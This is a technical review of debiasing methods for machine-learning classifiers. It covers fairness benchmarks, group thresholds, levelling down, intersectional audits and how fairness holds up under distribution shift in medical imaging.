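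The near-perfect fairness score may be a bad sign. MCDP also flagged almost the same share of each age group. Skin cancer becomes more common with age, so a classifier with equal true and false positive rates across age groups should flag more of the older patients, unless it flags malignant and benign lesions at almost the same rate. MCDP's yes-or-no answers were therefore probably of little use to a doctor, even though the scores behind them still carried information.

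Other trade-offs were smaller. On the celebrity photographs, GapReg raised the equalised-odds score from 81.9 to 93.9, while accuracy for the worse-off group fell from 83.8% to 83.2%. That drop fails the no-harm test, but many users would probably accept the trade-off.

The ordinary classifiers could have done even better with a different optimiser. The main comparison included only two, but in a separate experiment a third, AdamW, raised ordinary training's AUC for the worse-off group on Fitz17k from 88.4 to 90.5, level with the best debiasing method. Changing the optimiser made a bigger difference than most of the debiasing methods did, though those methods might also have gained from AdamW.

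### Combined methods and larger models

The evidence for combining methods is mixed. On a dataset of faces grouped by race, adding RandAugment to GroupDRO cut the accuracy gap from 2.4 points to 1.6, and the worse-off group did slightly better than under ordinary training. On the skin lesions, the same combination left the worse-off age group slightly below ordinary training. *FairSelect* (2026), which used both artificial and clinical data, reports that combinations generally improved fairness more than single methods. The largest gains came where the original model had large gaps, but several methods greatly reduced AUC.

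Tan and colleagues tested whether a larger model, trained on more varied data, would be fairer without any debiasing. They used vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and answer in text. The table gives averages over five datasets for the smallest and largest models in each of four families. Sizes are in billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

| Family | Sizes compared | Accuracy | Accuracy gap (points) |
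|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 7 / 34 | 68.2% / 70.8% | 3.9 / 7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7 / 72 | 77.4% / 78.4% | 2.9 / 3.4 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 / 27 | 67.3% / 75.8% | 10.5 / 3.2 |
| Llama 3.2 | 11 / 90 | 74.5% / 76.0% | 10.1 / 11.1 |

The larger version was more accurate in every family, but only Gemma's larger version had a smaller gap. The choice of family usually mattered more than size. Newer models have since overtaken all of these, so the figures are evidence about the effect of size rather than about current products. The researchers couldn't rule out that some of the test images were in the models' training data.

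### An audit of models that predict students' answers

Adaptive learning software uses models to predict whether a student will get the next question right, then chooses what the student should practise based on the prediction. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) audited four such models using two datasets, one of 15.9 million answers to mathematics questions and one of about 167,000 assessment results from the Open University in Britain.

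They measured bias as the area between the two groups' ROC curves:

ABROCA = ∫ |ROC_A(t) − ROC_B(t)| dt, for t from 0 to 1.

ROC_A(t) is the true positive rate in group A at the threshold that gives a false positive rate of t. The area is zero if the model separates right answers from wrong ones equally well in both groups at every threshold. The area ranged from 0.015 to 0.019 for gender at the Open University, and from 0.018 to 0.023 for pupils eligible for free school meals compared with other pupils in the mathematics data.

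Reweighting and adversarial training changed these figures by at most 0.0015 wherever the model stayed accurate. In the one exception, adversarial training cut the gender figure from 0.019 to 0.004 but also lowered the model's AUC from 0.839 to 0.711. The adversary could barely predict students' groups from the models' internal representations, so there may have been little group information to remove, although a new classifier might still have detected some. Dang and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap may come from noisier labels or less data for some groups, which neither method can fix.

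This negative result is limited because the audit covered only two methods, and reweighting aims at demographic parity rather than at ranking students equally well in each group. The researchers didn't test separate thresholds for each group. These could not have changed ABROCA, because a threshold only picks a point on an existing ROC curve, but they could have equalised the groups' error rates.

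### The case for simple group thresholds

The strongest case for debiasing is for one of its oldest and simplest methods, which sets a different decision threshold for each group. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained 11,000 models, mostly on US census data, to predict outcomes such as income and employment. They found that using this method on the most accurate model, with a threshold for each racial group, matched or beat every other method they tested, however large an equalised-odds gap was allowed.

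Many earlier papers reported methods that did better than adjusting thresholds, and Cruz and Hardt trace this to two mistakes. The first was comparing methods at different levels of fairness. Researchers usually set thresholds to make error rates exactly equal, while their own methods left a small gap. Suppose a new method has an accuracy of 78% and a gap of two points, while thresholds give 76% and no gap. The new method looks better, but thresholds that also allowed a two-point gap might give 78.5%.

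The second mistake was to compare methods that started from different models. A new method can beat group thresholds just because it starts from a better model. Cruz and Hardt correct for this by "unprocessing" debiased classifiers, which means choosing new group thresholds for accuracy alone. This shows how good a classifier's underlying scores are. They unprocessed every model, picked the most accurate one, and then set group thresholds on its scores to reduce the gap step by step.

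Hardt helped invent the winning method, which is a reason for some caution. But Cruz helped invent one of the losing methods, and the code and results are public. On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate underlying scores came from a model trained with one of the other fairness methods, which had apparently helped it predict better.

Thresholds depend on good scores, and the law also limits the use of someone's group in a decision. Scores close to the best possible are plausible for tables of census data but less certain for photographs, which Cruz and Hardt did not test. OxonFair, a toolkit that also adjusts a classifier's outputs after training, had uneven results in NH-Fair. In detecting whether a face was visible, it lowered the equalised-odds score from 96.5 to 83.4.

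Two studies from January 2026 also suggest that no method is best in every case. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* found that two methods of adjusting outputs, one of them a threshold optimiser, were not always robust across datasets. In the comparisons in *FairRF*, reweighting did best on demographic parity. Changing outputs to equalise odds did best on the average gap in true and false positive rates, and no method was clearly best on equal opportunity. *FairRF* also reports that its own search method beat the existing ones when judged on both accuracy and a more balanced measure of performance. That result needs independent testing, as it would for any new method.

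### Where debiasing clearly helped

The clearest gains in NH-Fair were on bird photographs, where the task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most training images showed the bird against its usual background. Last-layer retraining raised accuracy from 85.6% to 89.8% and the equalised-odds score from 66.5 to 97.8, far more than chance could explain. But the dataset's makers had pasted the birds onto the backgrounds, so the misleading background was easy to separate from the bird. Tan and colleagues warn that success on such data can make bias against people look easier to fix than it is.

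Debiasing methods also improved results on images of people. On Fitz17k, contrastive learning raised AUC for the worse-off skin-tone group from 88.4 to 89.8 and the equalised-odds score from 94.9 to 97.5. OxonFair raised the equalised-odds score to 99.3 and left the AUC unchanged. But AUC depends only on how the classifier ranks patients, so the adjusted classifier could have started to miss more cancers without any change in AUC.

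*FAIR-CARE* (Criscuolo, Salnitri and Martinenghi, 2026) compared 12 debiasing methods on seven health care datasets with six types of model. It reports that debiasing often reduces performance, but that some methods improved fairness with very little loss. This fits the earlier finding that separate thresholds barely reduced performance in four public programmes. Developers therefore have good reason to try a few methods, as long as they compare them with a tuned ordinary classifier.

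### Old data, coarse groups and accepted labels

Many benchmarks rely on data of little relevance to a modern user. The German credit data, which Agrawal and Chen both used, cover 1,000 people, date from 1973 to 1975, and record sex in a way that makes it impossible to recover reliably. The Adult income data come from the 1994 US census. Cruz and Hardt left out both the German data and COMPAS because of their flaws, and Criscuolo and colleagues chose health datasets partly to avoid such old standards. Newer data can involve tasks where errors do little harm, such as judging whether a celebrity has wavy hair.

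The groups are usually broad. NH-Fair's main results split people into only two, such as under and over 60, or lighter and darker skin. A method could help darker-skinned patients on average but harm older women among them, and these results would not show it. Tan and colleagues also ran a small experiment that grouped faces by both race and age. They found that gaps between groups could be severe, but careful tuning reduced them with little change in overall accuracy.

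Nearly all of these benchmarks also test on people from the same source as the training data, so we can't use them to predict how a method will perform at another hospital or in a later year.

They also use the recorded labels as the truth. *ABCFair* found that the ranking of methods can change when researchers score them against less biased labels. The student audit shows that results can also depend heavily on how a label is defined. Dang and colleagues counted an Open University assessment as correct if it scored at least 70, because about 96% of assessments passed the official mark of 40, which left few failures to predict. With the cut-off at 70, they found a gender gap of 0.015 to 0.019. For the same students and scores, the gap was about twice as large with a cut-off of 40 and not statistically significant with a cut-off of 60.

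## Who pays when a gap is closed?

When a gap between two groups shrinks, the worse-served group may have gained, the better-served group may have lost, or both. It's impossible to tell which from the size of the gap alone. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) describe a program that screens patients for lung cancer risk and misses more cancers among Black patients than among white ones. The table illustrates their example with made-up numbers for 100 future cancer patients in each group.

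| | Cancers found, white patients | Cancers found, Black patients | Gap | Cancers missed in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | 90 | 75 | 15 | 35 |
| Lower threshold for Black patients | 90 | 80 | 10 | 30 |
| Also a higher threshold for white patients | 80 | 80 | 0 | 40 |

Lowering the threshold for Black patients finds five more cancers but leads to more unnecessary scans. If the hospital won't accept more false alarms, it can still equalise the two rates by raising the threshold for white patients instead. The program then misses ten more cancers, all in white patients, and no Black patient is better off. Closing a gap by making results worse for the better-off group without improving them for the other is called levelling down.

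A search for the most accurate classifier without a gap tends to make some decisions worse for the better-served group, whether or not the other group needs this. Few hospitals would choose that on purpose. It happens because changes near the threshold reduce accuracy the least, and each further change in the same group reduces it more. If the first change in a group lowers accuracy by one unit, the second by two and so on, then ten changes in one group lower it by 55 units, while five changes in each of two groups lower it by 30.

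### How often do groups lose?

The worst results come from image classifiers. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) tested existing methods, including oversampling, adversarial training and penalties on the gap, on photographs of celebrities. All of them lowered accuracy for the gender on which the ordinary classifier was already less accurate. Accuracy for the other gender fell more, so the gap shrank.

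They explain this by splitting each group's error into three parts:

gap = |(N_A + B_A + V_A) − (N_B + B_B + V_B)|

N is the error from inconsistent labels, B is the error of a model that can't fit the data, and V is the extra error on new examples. A large network usually fits its training photographs perfectly, and each photograph has a single label, so N and B are close to zero and the gap comes almost entirely from V. A penalty calculated on the training photographs contains no information about V. It can still shrink the gap by making the network less accurate overall, since a classifier that guesses at random is equally inaccurate for every group.

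More varied data helped slightly. Zietlow and colleagues used an image generator to blend photographs of people with the same label, and added the results to the training data of the group with the worst results. With 10,000 original photographs, this raised accuracy for the worse-served gender from 85.7% to 85.9% but widened the gap in true positive rates from 23.2 points to 25.0. A developer who looked only at the gap would have rejected the improvement. However, in the study's main comparison the method lowered true positive rates, which would be a serious drawback in a medical test. These results come from one dataset, and NH-Fair's no-harm test later gave more mixed results on images.

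The same can happen with text classifiers. In *Do Not Harm Protected Groups in Debiasing Language Representation Models*, Zhu, Stureborg and Fain (2023) trained a classifier to identify which of 28 professions a short online biography described, and applied four debiasing methods. The gap in the table is the typical difference between women's and men's true positive rates within a profession.

| Method | Gap (points) | True positive rate, women | True positive rate, men |
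|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7 | 80.6% | 78.7% |
| Equal opportunity | 12.0 | 73.4% | 71.4% |
| Repeated projection | 12.1 | 78.9% | 76.8% |
| Added biographies with gender swapped | 14.2 | 80.6% | 78.5% |
| Separate classifiers for women and men | 15.6 | 80.6% | 78.7% |

The equal-opportunity method and repeated projection narrowed the gap by almost the same amount, but the equal-opportunity method reduced performance for both sexes about four times as much. Projection used a different encoding of the text, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, most of that loss seems to come from a poor method rather than from narrowing the gap. These results are averages, and the gap grew in 14% of professions with projection and in 39% with each of the other three methods.

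In tabular data, by contrast, closing a gap mostly transfers benefits from the better-off group to the worse-off one. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eight debiasing methods on 32 tasks involving income, credit, reoffending, bank marketing and health care. The better-off group's true positive rate fell in 50.8% of the 256 tests and rose in 7.4%, while the worse-off group's rose in 55.5% and fell in 4.3%. With reweighting, for example, the average share of favourable decisions went from 48.9% to 44.6% in the better-off group and from 34.8% to 38.5% in the other. The models misclassified about 9% of their training data, so the methods had errors to correct, unlike in a network that has memorised its training photographs.

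Chen and colleagues call the pattern zero-sum, but one of their experiments suggests that it need not be. They tested MirrorFair, a method that combines a model trained on the original records with one trained on copies with the protected attribute changed. They applied it only to the worse-off group and kept the ordinary classifier's decisions for everyone else. Compared with applying MirrorFair to everyone, this raised the better-off group's share of favourable decisions in 19 of the 32 tasks and lowered it in one. The worse-off group's share was unchanged in 31 tasks, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Much of the better-off group's loss when the method was applied to everyone had therefore not helped the worse-off group. However, the restricted version left a larger gap between the groups in half of the tasks and made about one more favourable decision per 100 people. An employer with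 a fixed number of jobs could not make those extra favourable decisions, though a bank perhaps could.

### The levelling-down objection

Philosophers debated such cases long before classifiers existed. If equality is good in itself, making some people worse off until everyone is equal is an improvement in at least one respect, even if nobody gains. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of a government that removes inequality in public housing by abolishing public housing. The levelling-down objection is that a change that benefits nobody can't be an improvement in any respect.

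Most egalitarians answer that equality is one value among several. They can hold that abolishing public housing removes an inequality but is still a terrible policy because of what happens to the tenants. Other theories of justice avoid the problem because they give no reason to miss ten more cancers. Some give extra weight to benefits for the worst off, and others require only that everyone reach a decent minimum.

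The objection has much less force where places are scarce. Say a company has 20 jobs, and 100 suitable men and 100 suitable women apply. Its classifier picks 14 men and 6 women. If the company changes the rule to pick 10 of each, four men lose a job and four women get one, so the change does benefit someone. With only 20 jobs, the company could not hire four more women without hiring four fewer men. It could also close the gap by hiring 6 of each and leaving eight jobs empty, which would be levelling down. The gap is zero in both cases, so anyone judging the change needs to see the numbers for each group.

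Diagnosis usually differs from hiring, because finding one patient's cancer doesn't use up another patient's diagnosis. But if a hospital has only 500 scans to give out, each scan for a Black patient is one a white patient doesn't get, which makes the case more like hiring. A hospital that makes results worse for one group should be able to say what this freed up and who received it.

Another reply is that an unequal burden of error is wrong in itself, whatever the total number of errors. A Black patient whose cancer the program missed can complain that the hospital chose a tool that protects other people better. I think most readers would take that complaint seriously.

 

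But raising the threshold for white patients does not change that patient's own risk. Repairing the tool, or not using it until it works, would be better. The same complaint is stronger in the hiring example, because spreading the rejections evenly raises a suitable woman's chance of a job from 6% to 10%.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality with minimum rates that the classifier must reach for every group. With a minimum of 80% in the cancer example, lowering the threshold for Black patients would be enough, and the hospital would have no reason to make anyone worse off. Somebody would still have to choose the minimum, and a gap above it could last indefinitely.

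### Young women and old men

So far each person has belonged to one of two groups, but everyone has a gender, a race and an age. A lender could approve every young man and every old woman who applies, and nobody else.

| Approved | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
| Old | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
| All ages | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Separate audits by sex and by age can find no gap even when a lender rejects every young woman and every old man. Comparing approval rates across the four combinations of sex and age would reveal the problem. If those four rates are within five points of one another, the rates by sex and by age must be too, because the rate for women, for example, is an average of the rates for young and old women.

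The number of groups grows very quickly as attributes are combined. Two sexes, five races, five age bands and a yes-or-no question about disability make 100 combinations. An auditor who also wants to catch patterns like the lender's, which favours two of the small groups together, faces 2¹⁰⁰ possible collections of groups, or about 10³⁰, which is too many to check one by one. The auditor can instead train a second classifier to look for the kinds of people the first one gets wrong. But no known method is guaranteed to find the worst group quickly in every case, so a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that the classifier is fair.

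Dividing people into combinations of gender, race and age also shrinks the samples, which widens the margins of error. If 10,000 people whose true label is negative were spread evenly across 100 combinations, each would contain only 100 people. Real groups are uneven, so some may contain almost nobody. Testing 100 groups at the usual 5% significance level will produce about five false alarms even if the classifier treats them all alike.

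Michael Kearns and colleagues proposed in 2018 to weight each group's gap by the group's size. This makes the measurement steadier, but Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues point out in *Fair Without Leveling Down* (2023) that it may leave small groups unprotected. A 30-point gap for 1% of the population would count for less than a one-point gap for half of it.

A popular alternative compares the best-served group with the worst-served one, whatever their sizes, so a classifier can improve its score by levelling down, that is, by doing worse on the best-served group. Maheshwari and colleagues compare a classifier whose true positive rates run from 50% in the worst group to 60% in the best with another whose rates run from 65% to 95%. The first scores better because its gap is smaller, although the second is better for both groups. Overall accuracy barely changes when one of many small groups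 is served worse. With 100 equal groups, cutting the best group's accuracy from 95% to 65% lowers the overall figure by only 0.3 points. Maheshwari and colleagues also tested several popular training methods using a measure that includes how well the worst group does, and found that the methods did not consistently improve on ordinary training.

### Correcting one attribute at a time

Correcting a classifier's sex bias can make it less fair across age groups. In the next example, the lender closes the gap between men and women by approving the 40 women just below the threshold, who are mostly young.

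| Approved, out of 100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Young men | 60 | 60 |
| Old men | 60 | 60 |
| Young women | 50 | 80 |
| Old women | 30 | 40 |
| Gap by sex (points) | 20 | 0 |
| Gap by age (points) | 10 | 20 |

Old women started with the lowest approval rate and still have it. The outcome depends on who is near the threshold. If 25 of the 40 women had been old, the gap by sex would have closed and the gap by age would have halved. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which reducing bias on one attribute increased it on others.

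Correcting for two attributes together seems safer. Chen and colleagues ranked the four combined groups by how often their members had the favourable outcome in the training data, then tried seven methods of joint correction on 12 tasks.

| Group | Tests in which favourable decisions rose | Tests in which they fell |
|---|---|---|
| Most favoured | 15 | 41 |
| Second | 23 | 25 |
| Third | 38 | 12 |
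| Least favoured | 57 | 4 |

When a gap was closed, the most favoured group lost out most often and the least favoured group rarely did. The second group lost out about half the time, which a comparison of only the top and bottom groups would not show.

The choice of groups also affects whether a method works. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) trained classifiers on data with a misleading association and tested them on data without it. In all four datasets, the results of GroupDRO and resampling depended heavily on how the researchers had divided people into groups.

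### Which individuals gain and lose?

Group figures don't show which people's outcomes change. If two developers each repair the running example by cancelling 180 of group A's flags at random, only about 65 people will have their flags cancelled by both. Another 230 will keep their flag under one classifier and lose it under the other. Both classifiers satisfy demographic parity and are about equally accurate, so neither measure gives a reason to prefer one. A lottery can be a fair way to share out places among people with equal claims, but an organisation that settles cases this way is running an undisclosed lottery.

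Researchers can test individual treatment more directly by changing only a person's protected attributes and checking whether the score changes. Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* with neural networks trained on census and bank marketing data. They counted any change of more than 0.05 as individual discrimination. To measure its severity, they divided the scores into 20 equal bands and counted how many the same person could land in. A person who can land in all 20 might get almost any score, depending on attributes such as race and sex.

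They then retrained 18 of the networks on discriminatory cases their search had found. Accuracy fell by no more than two points. The number of cases fell in 12 networks and rose in six. The worst case got worse in six networks, improved in four and stayed the same in eight, four of which were already at the maximum of 20. In one network the number of cases dropped from 1,608 to 264, while the worst case went from six bands to nine. Only three of the 18 networks had fewer cases but a more severe worst case, and in one of those the change in the worst case was tiny. Even so, a drop in the number of cases is poor evidence that the worst case has improved.

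These figures describe invented people, some of them unrealistic, because the search changes only race or age. They don't measure the share of real applicants who would be affected. Akash and colleagues also tested rules that stop the original network from answering where its score depends heavily on protected attributes. In two thirds of the networks, these rules reduced the worst case more than retraining did. Someone else then has to decide the applications the network doesn't answer, and those applicants may wait longer.

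## Does a debiased classifier stay fair on new people and in new places?

A hospital that buys a debiased classifier will use it on patients who may be older or sicker than those in the training data, and whose scans may come from different machines. Researchers call this mismatch distribution shift. It can make error rates that were equal across groups unequal, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

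### Why equal error rates need not transfer

Suppose a model is used to diagnose a disease that can be mild or severe. In group B, it detects 60% of mild cases and all severe ones. At the hospital that developed the model, half of group B's cases are mild, so the true positive rate for group B is 80%, the same as for group A. At a second hospital, 80% of group B's cases are mild, perhaps because doctors there screen people earlier, so the rate for group B is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 100% = 68%. If group A's rate is still 80%, the model has a 12-point gap at the second hospital, even though the first hospital's audit correctly found none.

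*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) proves that equalised odds transfers, however much base rates change, as long as the inputs for ill people in each group keep the same distribution, and so do the inputs for healthy people. The second hospital breaks this condition because mild cases look different from severe ones.

Demographic parity and predictive parity can fail even when the condition holds. If group B's base rate in the running example rises from 20% to 40%, its true and false positive rates stay at 80% and 20%. But the classifier now flags 44% of the group instead of 32%, and 73% of those flags are correct instead of 50%. A classifier adjusted for demographic parity at one hospital will therefore usually violate it at another.

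Asiaee and Aryan also show how a hospital can estimate its base rates without knowing who is ill. If a model has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%, and it flags 44% of group B, the base rate must be 40%. The hospital can then reset its thresholds. However, this estimate relies on the same condition. If 20% of group B are ill at the hospital with many mild cases, the model will miss more of them and flag 29.6% of the group, so the hospital will estimate a base rate of only 16%.

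### Early evidence from chest X-rays

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on three large American datasets, separately and combined (707,626 images in total). They measured underdiagnosis, the share of ill patients whom the model labelled "no finding". In the Boston data, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and people with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. The models also underdiagnosed women and younger patients more often in the Stanford data and the combined data.

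In the third dataset, from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the models underdiagnosed men and patients over 80 the most. The figure for patients over 80 is unreliable because the test data included few of them. The NIH hospital's patients are also unusual, because it admits only people whose illnesses its researchers are studying. Apparently, the same training procedure can disadvantage different groups at different hospitals.

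Base rates may explain part of the pattern. Younger patients are ill less often, which could lead a model to favour "no finding" for them. The model's "no finding" predictions tended to be correct more often for women than for men, and for younger patients than for older ones. As with COMPAS, which group looks worse off depends on the measure. The labels were another weakness, because software had extracted them from medical records that may already reflect doctors' biases.

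*MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) was the first large test of whether debiasing helps at a new site. It compared ordinary training with ten other methods, including resampling, GroupDRO and adversarial training, using more than 7,000 models trained on ten medical imaging datasets. No method was significantly better than ordinary training, whether the patients came from the same source as the training data or a new one. Some methods ranked above ordinary training on the original source but below it on a new one.

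The evidence on new sites comes from only two pairs of datasets, one of them a few hundred brain scans, so the tests could have missed a modest benefit. SWAD, which averages a model's weights over many training steps, ranked first for worst-group and overall AUC in both settings, but not by a significant margin. Choosing among ordinary models by their worst group's AUC instead of overall performance did significantly improve that group's results on patients from the same source.

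### Demographic shortcuts at home and elsewhere

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. Since neural networks can predict race from an X-ray, a disease model might use race as a shortcut. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, studied this with six collections of chest X-rays.

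| Dataset | Location | Images | Race recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Boston | 357,167 | Yes |
| CheXpert | Stanford | 222,792 | Yes |
| NIH | Bethesda | 112,120 | No |
| SIIM | Bethesda | 11,582 | No |
| PadChest | Alicante, Spain | 144,478 | No |
| VinDr | Hanoi, Vietnam | 6,354 | No |

The researchers trained 3,456 models on the Boston data for four diagnostic tasks, grouping patients by age, race, sex, or sex and race together. They compared ordinary training with resampling, GroupDRO, two adversarial methods (DANN and CDANN) and a method that averages the model's weights. They compared groups by the share of ill patients whom the model labelled healthy for the "no finding" task, and by the share of cases it missed for the three diseases.

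To measure how much demographic information a model encoded, the researchers froze its internal representation and trained a simple classifier to predict patients' demographics from it. Models that encoded more about an attribute tended to have larger gaps for that attribute. The correlation was 0.82 for age in the "no finding" task and 0.59 for sex in detecting a collapsed lung. These correlations are what one would expect if the models used the demographic information, but they don't prove it.

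Debiasing worked well in Boston. In detecting an enlarged heart, ordinary models had a gap of about 20 percentage points in the rate of missed cases between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. GroupDRO and DANN produced models that closed the gap and had a similar AUC. This result is better than MEDFAIR's, perhaps because MEDFAIR mainly measured the gap in AUC, which is harder to change than error rates at a threshold. However, in the "no finding" task, models with smaller gaps in error rates had larger gaps in calibration, as one would expect from the impossibility theorems. They were also less precise.

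Yang and colleagues then tested the models on the other five datasets. Models with a higher AUC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUC elsewhere, but fairness transferred much less reliably. They compared the gaps in Boston and elsewhere for 16 combinations of task and patient grouping. In five combinations, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, the correlation was positive but weak. The correlation was 0.98 for detecting fluid around the lungs with patients grouped by age, but −0.50 for detecting a collapsed lung with patients grouped by sex and race. Testing in Boston was therefore informative for about half of the combinations, but a hospital can't tell in advance which ones. The findings on race come from only two American hospitals because the other datasets don't record race.

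A simple equation shows where a new gap comes from:

gap at the new site = gap at home + (change in group 1's error rate − change in group 2's error rate)

In one case, Yang and colleagues trained an ordinary model at Stanford and tested it in Boston. At Stanford, the share of ill patients whom the model called healthy differed between women and men by only 0.1 percentage points. In Boston, this share was higher than at Stanford by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, so the gap grew to 3.2 points. Debiasing the model at Stanford could not have removed this gap, because there was almost no gap to correct there.

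### When patients' ages change

Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation*, tested the effect of a shift in patient age under controlled conditions. They drew training and test patients from the same dataset but made the two groups increasingly different in age. They did this for enlarged hearts in the Boston data and for fluid around the lungs in the Stanford data. They measured how much the odds of a positive result change with each decade of age among patients with the same true diagnosis, so a classifier with no age trend would score zero.

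| Method | Enlarged heart: no added shift / largest shift | Fluid around the lungs: no added shift / largest shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 32.2% / 32.3% | 17.6% / 18.2% |
| Resampling by age | 30.9% / 38.0% | 12.3% / 15.6% |
| Adversarial training | 21.7% / 32.2% | 11.8% / 17.6% |
| GroupDRO | 21.3% / 35.9% | 12.5% / 16.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 24.2% / 30.3% | 11.8% / 13.3% |
| The researchers' own method | 17.7% / 23.5% | 7.5% / 8.8% |

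Models trained the ordinary way depended strongly on age but barely changed as the shift grew. In the heart task, adversarial training went from 21.73% to 32.22% and lost its whole advantage, while resampling and GroupDRO ended up worse than ordinary training. In the lung task, the debiasing methods kept some of their advantage.

The researchers' own method constrains the model less than adversarial training does. It fits a straight line relating the size of the model's error on each patient to the patient's age, and penalises the square of the line's slope. It does this separately for ill and healthy patients, and reduces the penalty when a batch of training images covers only a narrow range of ages. The model can still use age in more complicated ways, which matters because age is medically relevant. On average, the method lowered AUC by 0.34 points in the heart task and 0.15 in the lung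 task, while Just Train Twice lowered it by 2.76 and 3.62.

The method's inventors ran these tests themselves and varied only the patients' ages. Moving to another hospital also changes the equipment, the mix of diseases and the way doctors record diagnoses, so the method still needs to be tested across hospitals.

### Medical foundation models

Many developers now adapt a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data for many possible uses, instead of training an imaging model from scratch. Evidence is mixed on whether more varied training data makes these models fairer in new places.

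*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared a vision-language model with board-certified radiologists on chest X-rays from five international datasets. The model underdiagnosed women, younger patients and Black patients, and its gaps were consistently larger than the radiologists'. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) reports better results for a brain-scan model, whose AUC was broadly similar across age, sex and race. The main exceptions were gaps between makes of scanner on two types of scan, probably because Siemens machines had produced most of the training data. Such gaps can lead to racial gaps if, for example, Black patients more often go to hospitals that use a different make.

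### Choosing models that encode less about patients

A developer usually has to choose a model before seeing any data from the hospital that will use it. Yang and colleagues tested eight rules for choosing one using only data from the home site. They excluded models with a poor AUC, then compared the model selected under each rule with the one that turned out to be fairest at the new site, across 42 combinations of dataset, task and attribute. On average, choosing the model that encoded the least demographic information gave smaller fairness gaps at new sites than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the home site. Among training methods, DANN, which removes demographic information, transferred best. The published p-values are as small as 10⁻¹¹⁷, which greatly overstates how certain the advantage is. Forty-two settings are far too few to produce such a figure, so it must come from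 comparing many resampled averages.

Later work casts doubt on whether the rule is general. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) adapted a foundation model called Rad-DINO to detect eight chest conditions. Versions that used only its early layers encoded race more weakly than those that used later layers, with an AUC of about 0.87 compared with 0.95. Yet the early-layer versions had some of the largest gaps between groups. The researchers concluded that developers have to measure fairness directly for each task.

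The two studies don't flatly contradict each other. Gupta and colleagues used one dataset, so they didn't test transfer, and they measured gaps in AUC. If a model uses race to raise every Black patient's score by the same amount, its error rates change but its AUC within each group does not. Gupta and colleagues would therefore have missed that kind of shortcut, which Yang and colleagues would have detected.

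How easily a model can recognise the group may also matter. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports how methods that remove group information performed on data that differed from the training data. Removal improved accuracy for the disadvantaged group without harming the others when images clearly revealed the group, but made accuracy substantially worse for both groups when they did not. It therefore seems reasonable to choose the model that encodes less group information when models otherwise look equally good, but this can't replace a test on local patients.

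### Recalibrating on local patients

A hospital can recalibrate a model by adjusting its scores to fit local patients, without retraining it. In *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*, researchers recalibrated a model already in use in a large health system. They measured its errors with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the actual outcome, so lower is better. Recalibration lowered the score from 0.30 to 0.23 for Black patients and from 0.24 to 0.19 for white patients. Some differences in calibration between the two groups remained.

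Adjusting everyone's scores in the same way can also make a classifier less fair. *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults* reports that a standard correction improved calibration overall but widened the differences between groups. For example, if a model overestimates risk by 10 points in a large group and underestimates it by 2 points in a small one, lowering every score by 9 points leaves the large group's risk only 1 point too high but the small group's 11 points too low.

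Separate adjustments for each group avoid this, and may even undo a shortcut. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, studied models that had learned to diagnose a collapsed lung from the chest drain that doctors use to treat it. Suppose 75% of training patients with a drain had a collapsed lung, and 25% of those without one did. An X-ray with no other useful information then gets a score of 0.75 if it shows a drain and 0.25 if it doesn't. Recalibration to a common base rate q changes the odds in each group as follows, where p is the group's base rate in the training data:

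new odds = old odds × [(1 − p)/p] × [q/(1 − q)]

With q = 0.5, both scores become 0.5, and the drain no longer affects the diagnosis. In one experiment, this kind of recalibration raised AUC from 0.23 to 0.73 on images where the drain pointed to the wrong answer, but lowered it from 0.995 to 0.73 on images where the drain pointed to the right one. Each test used only about 100 images.

A model shouldn't diagnose a disease from its treatment, but recalibrating old and young patients to the same rate of heart disease would discard a real difference in risk. The method also requires knowing each patient's group at decision time and having enough local cases to fit a separate curve for each group. In a kidney injury example from *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, a standard formula gives a minimum sample size of 511 patients, but a random sample of that size from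 the study's data would include about 40 Black and 13 Asian patients.

### How many patients does monitoring need?

Yang and colleagues recommend that hospitals continuously monitor a model's performance in each group. Their results show why monitoring is necessary, but not how quickly it would detect a problem. A debiased model's bias can even reverse direction once the model is in use, as Amsterdam found in its welfare pilot.

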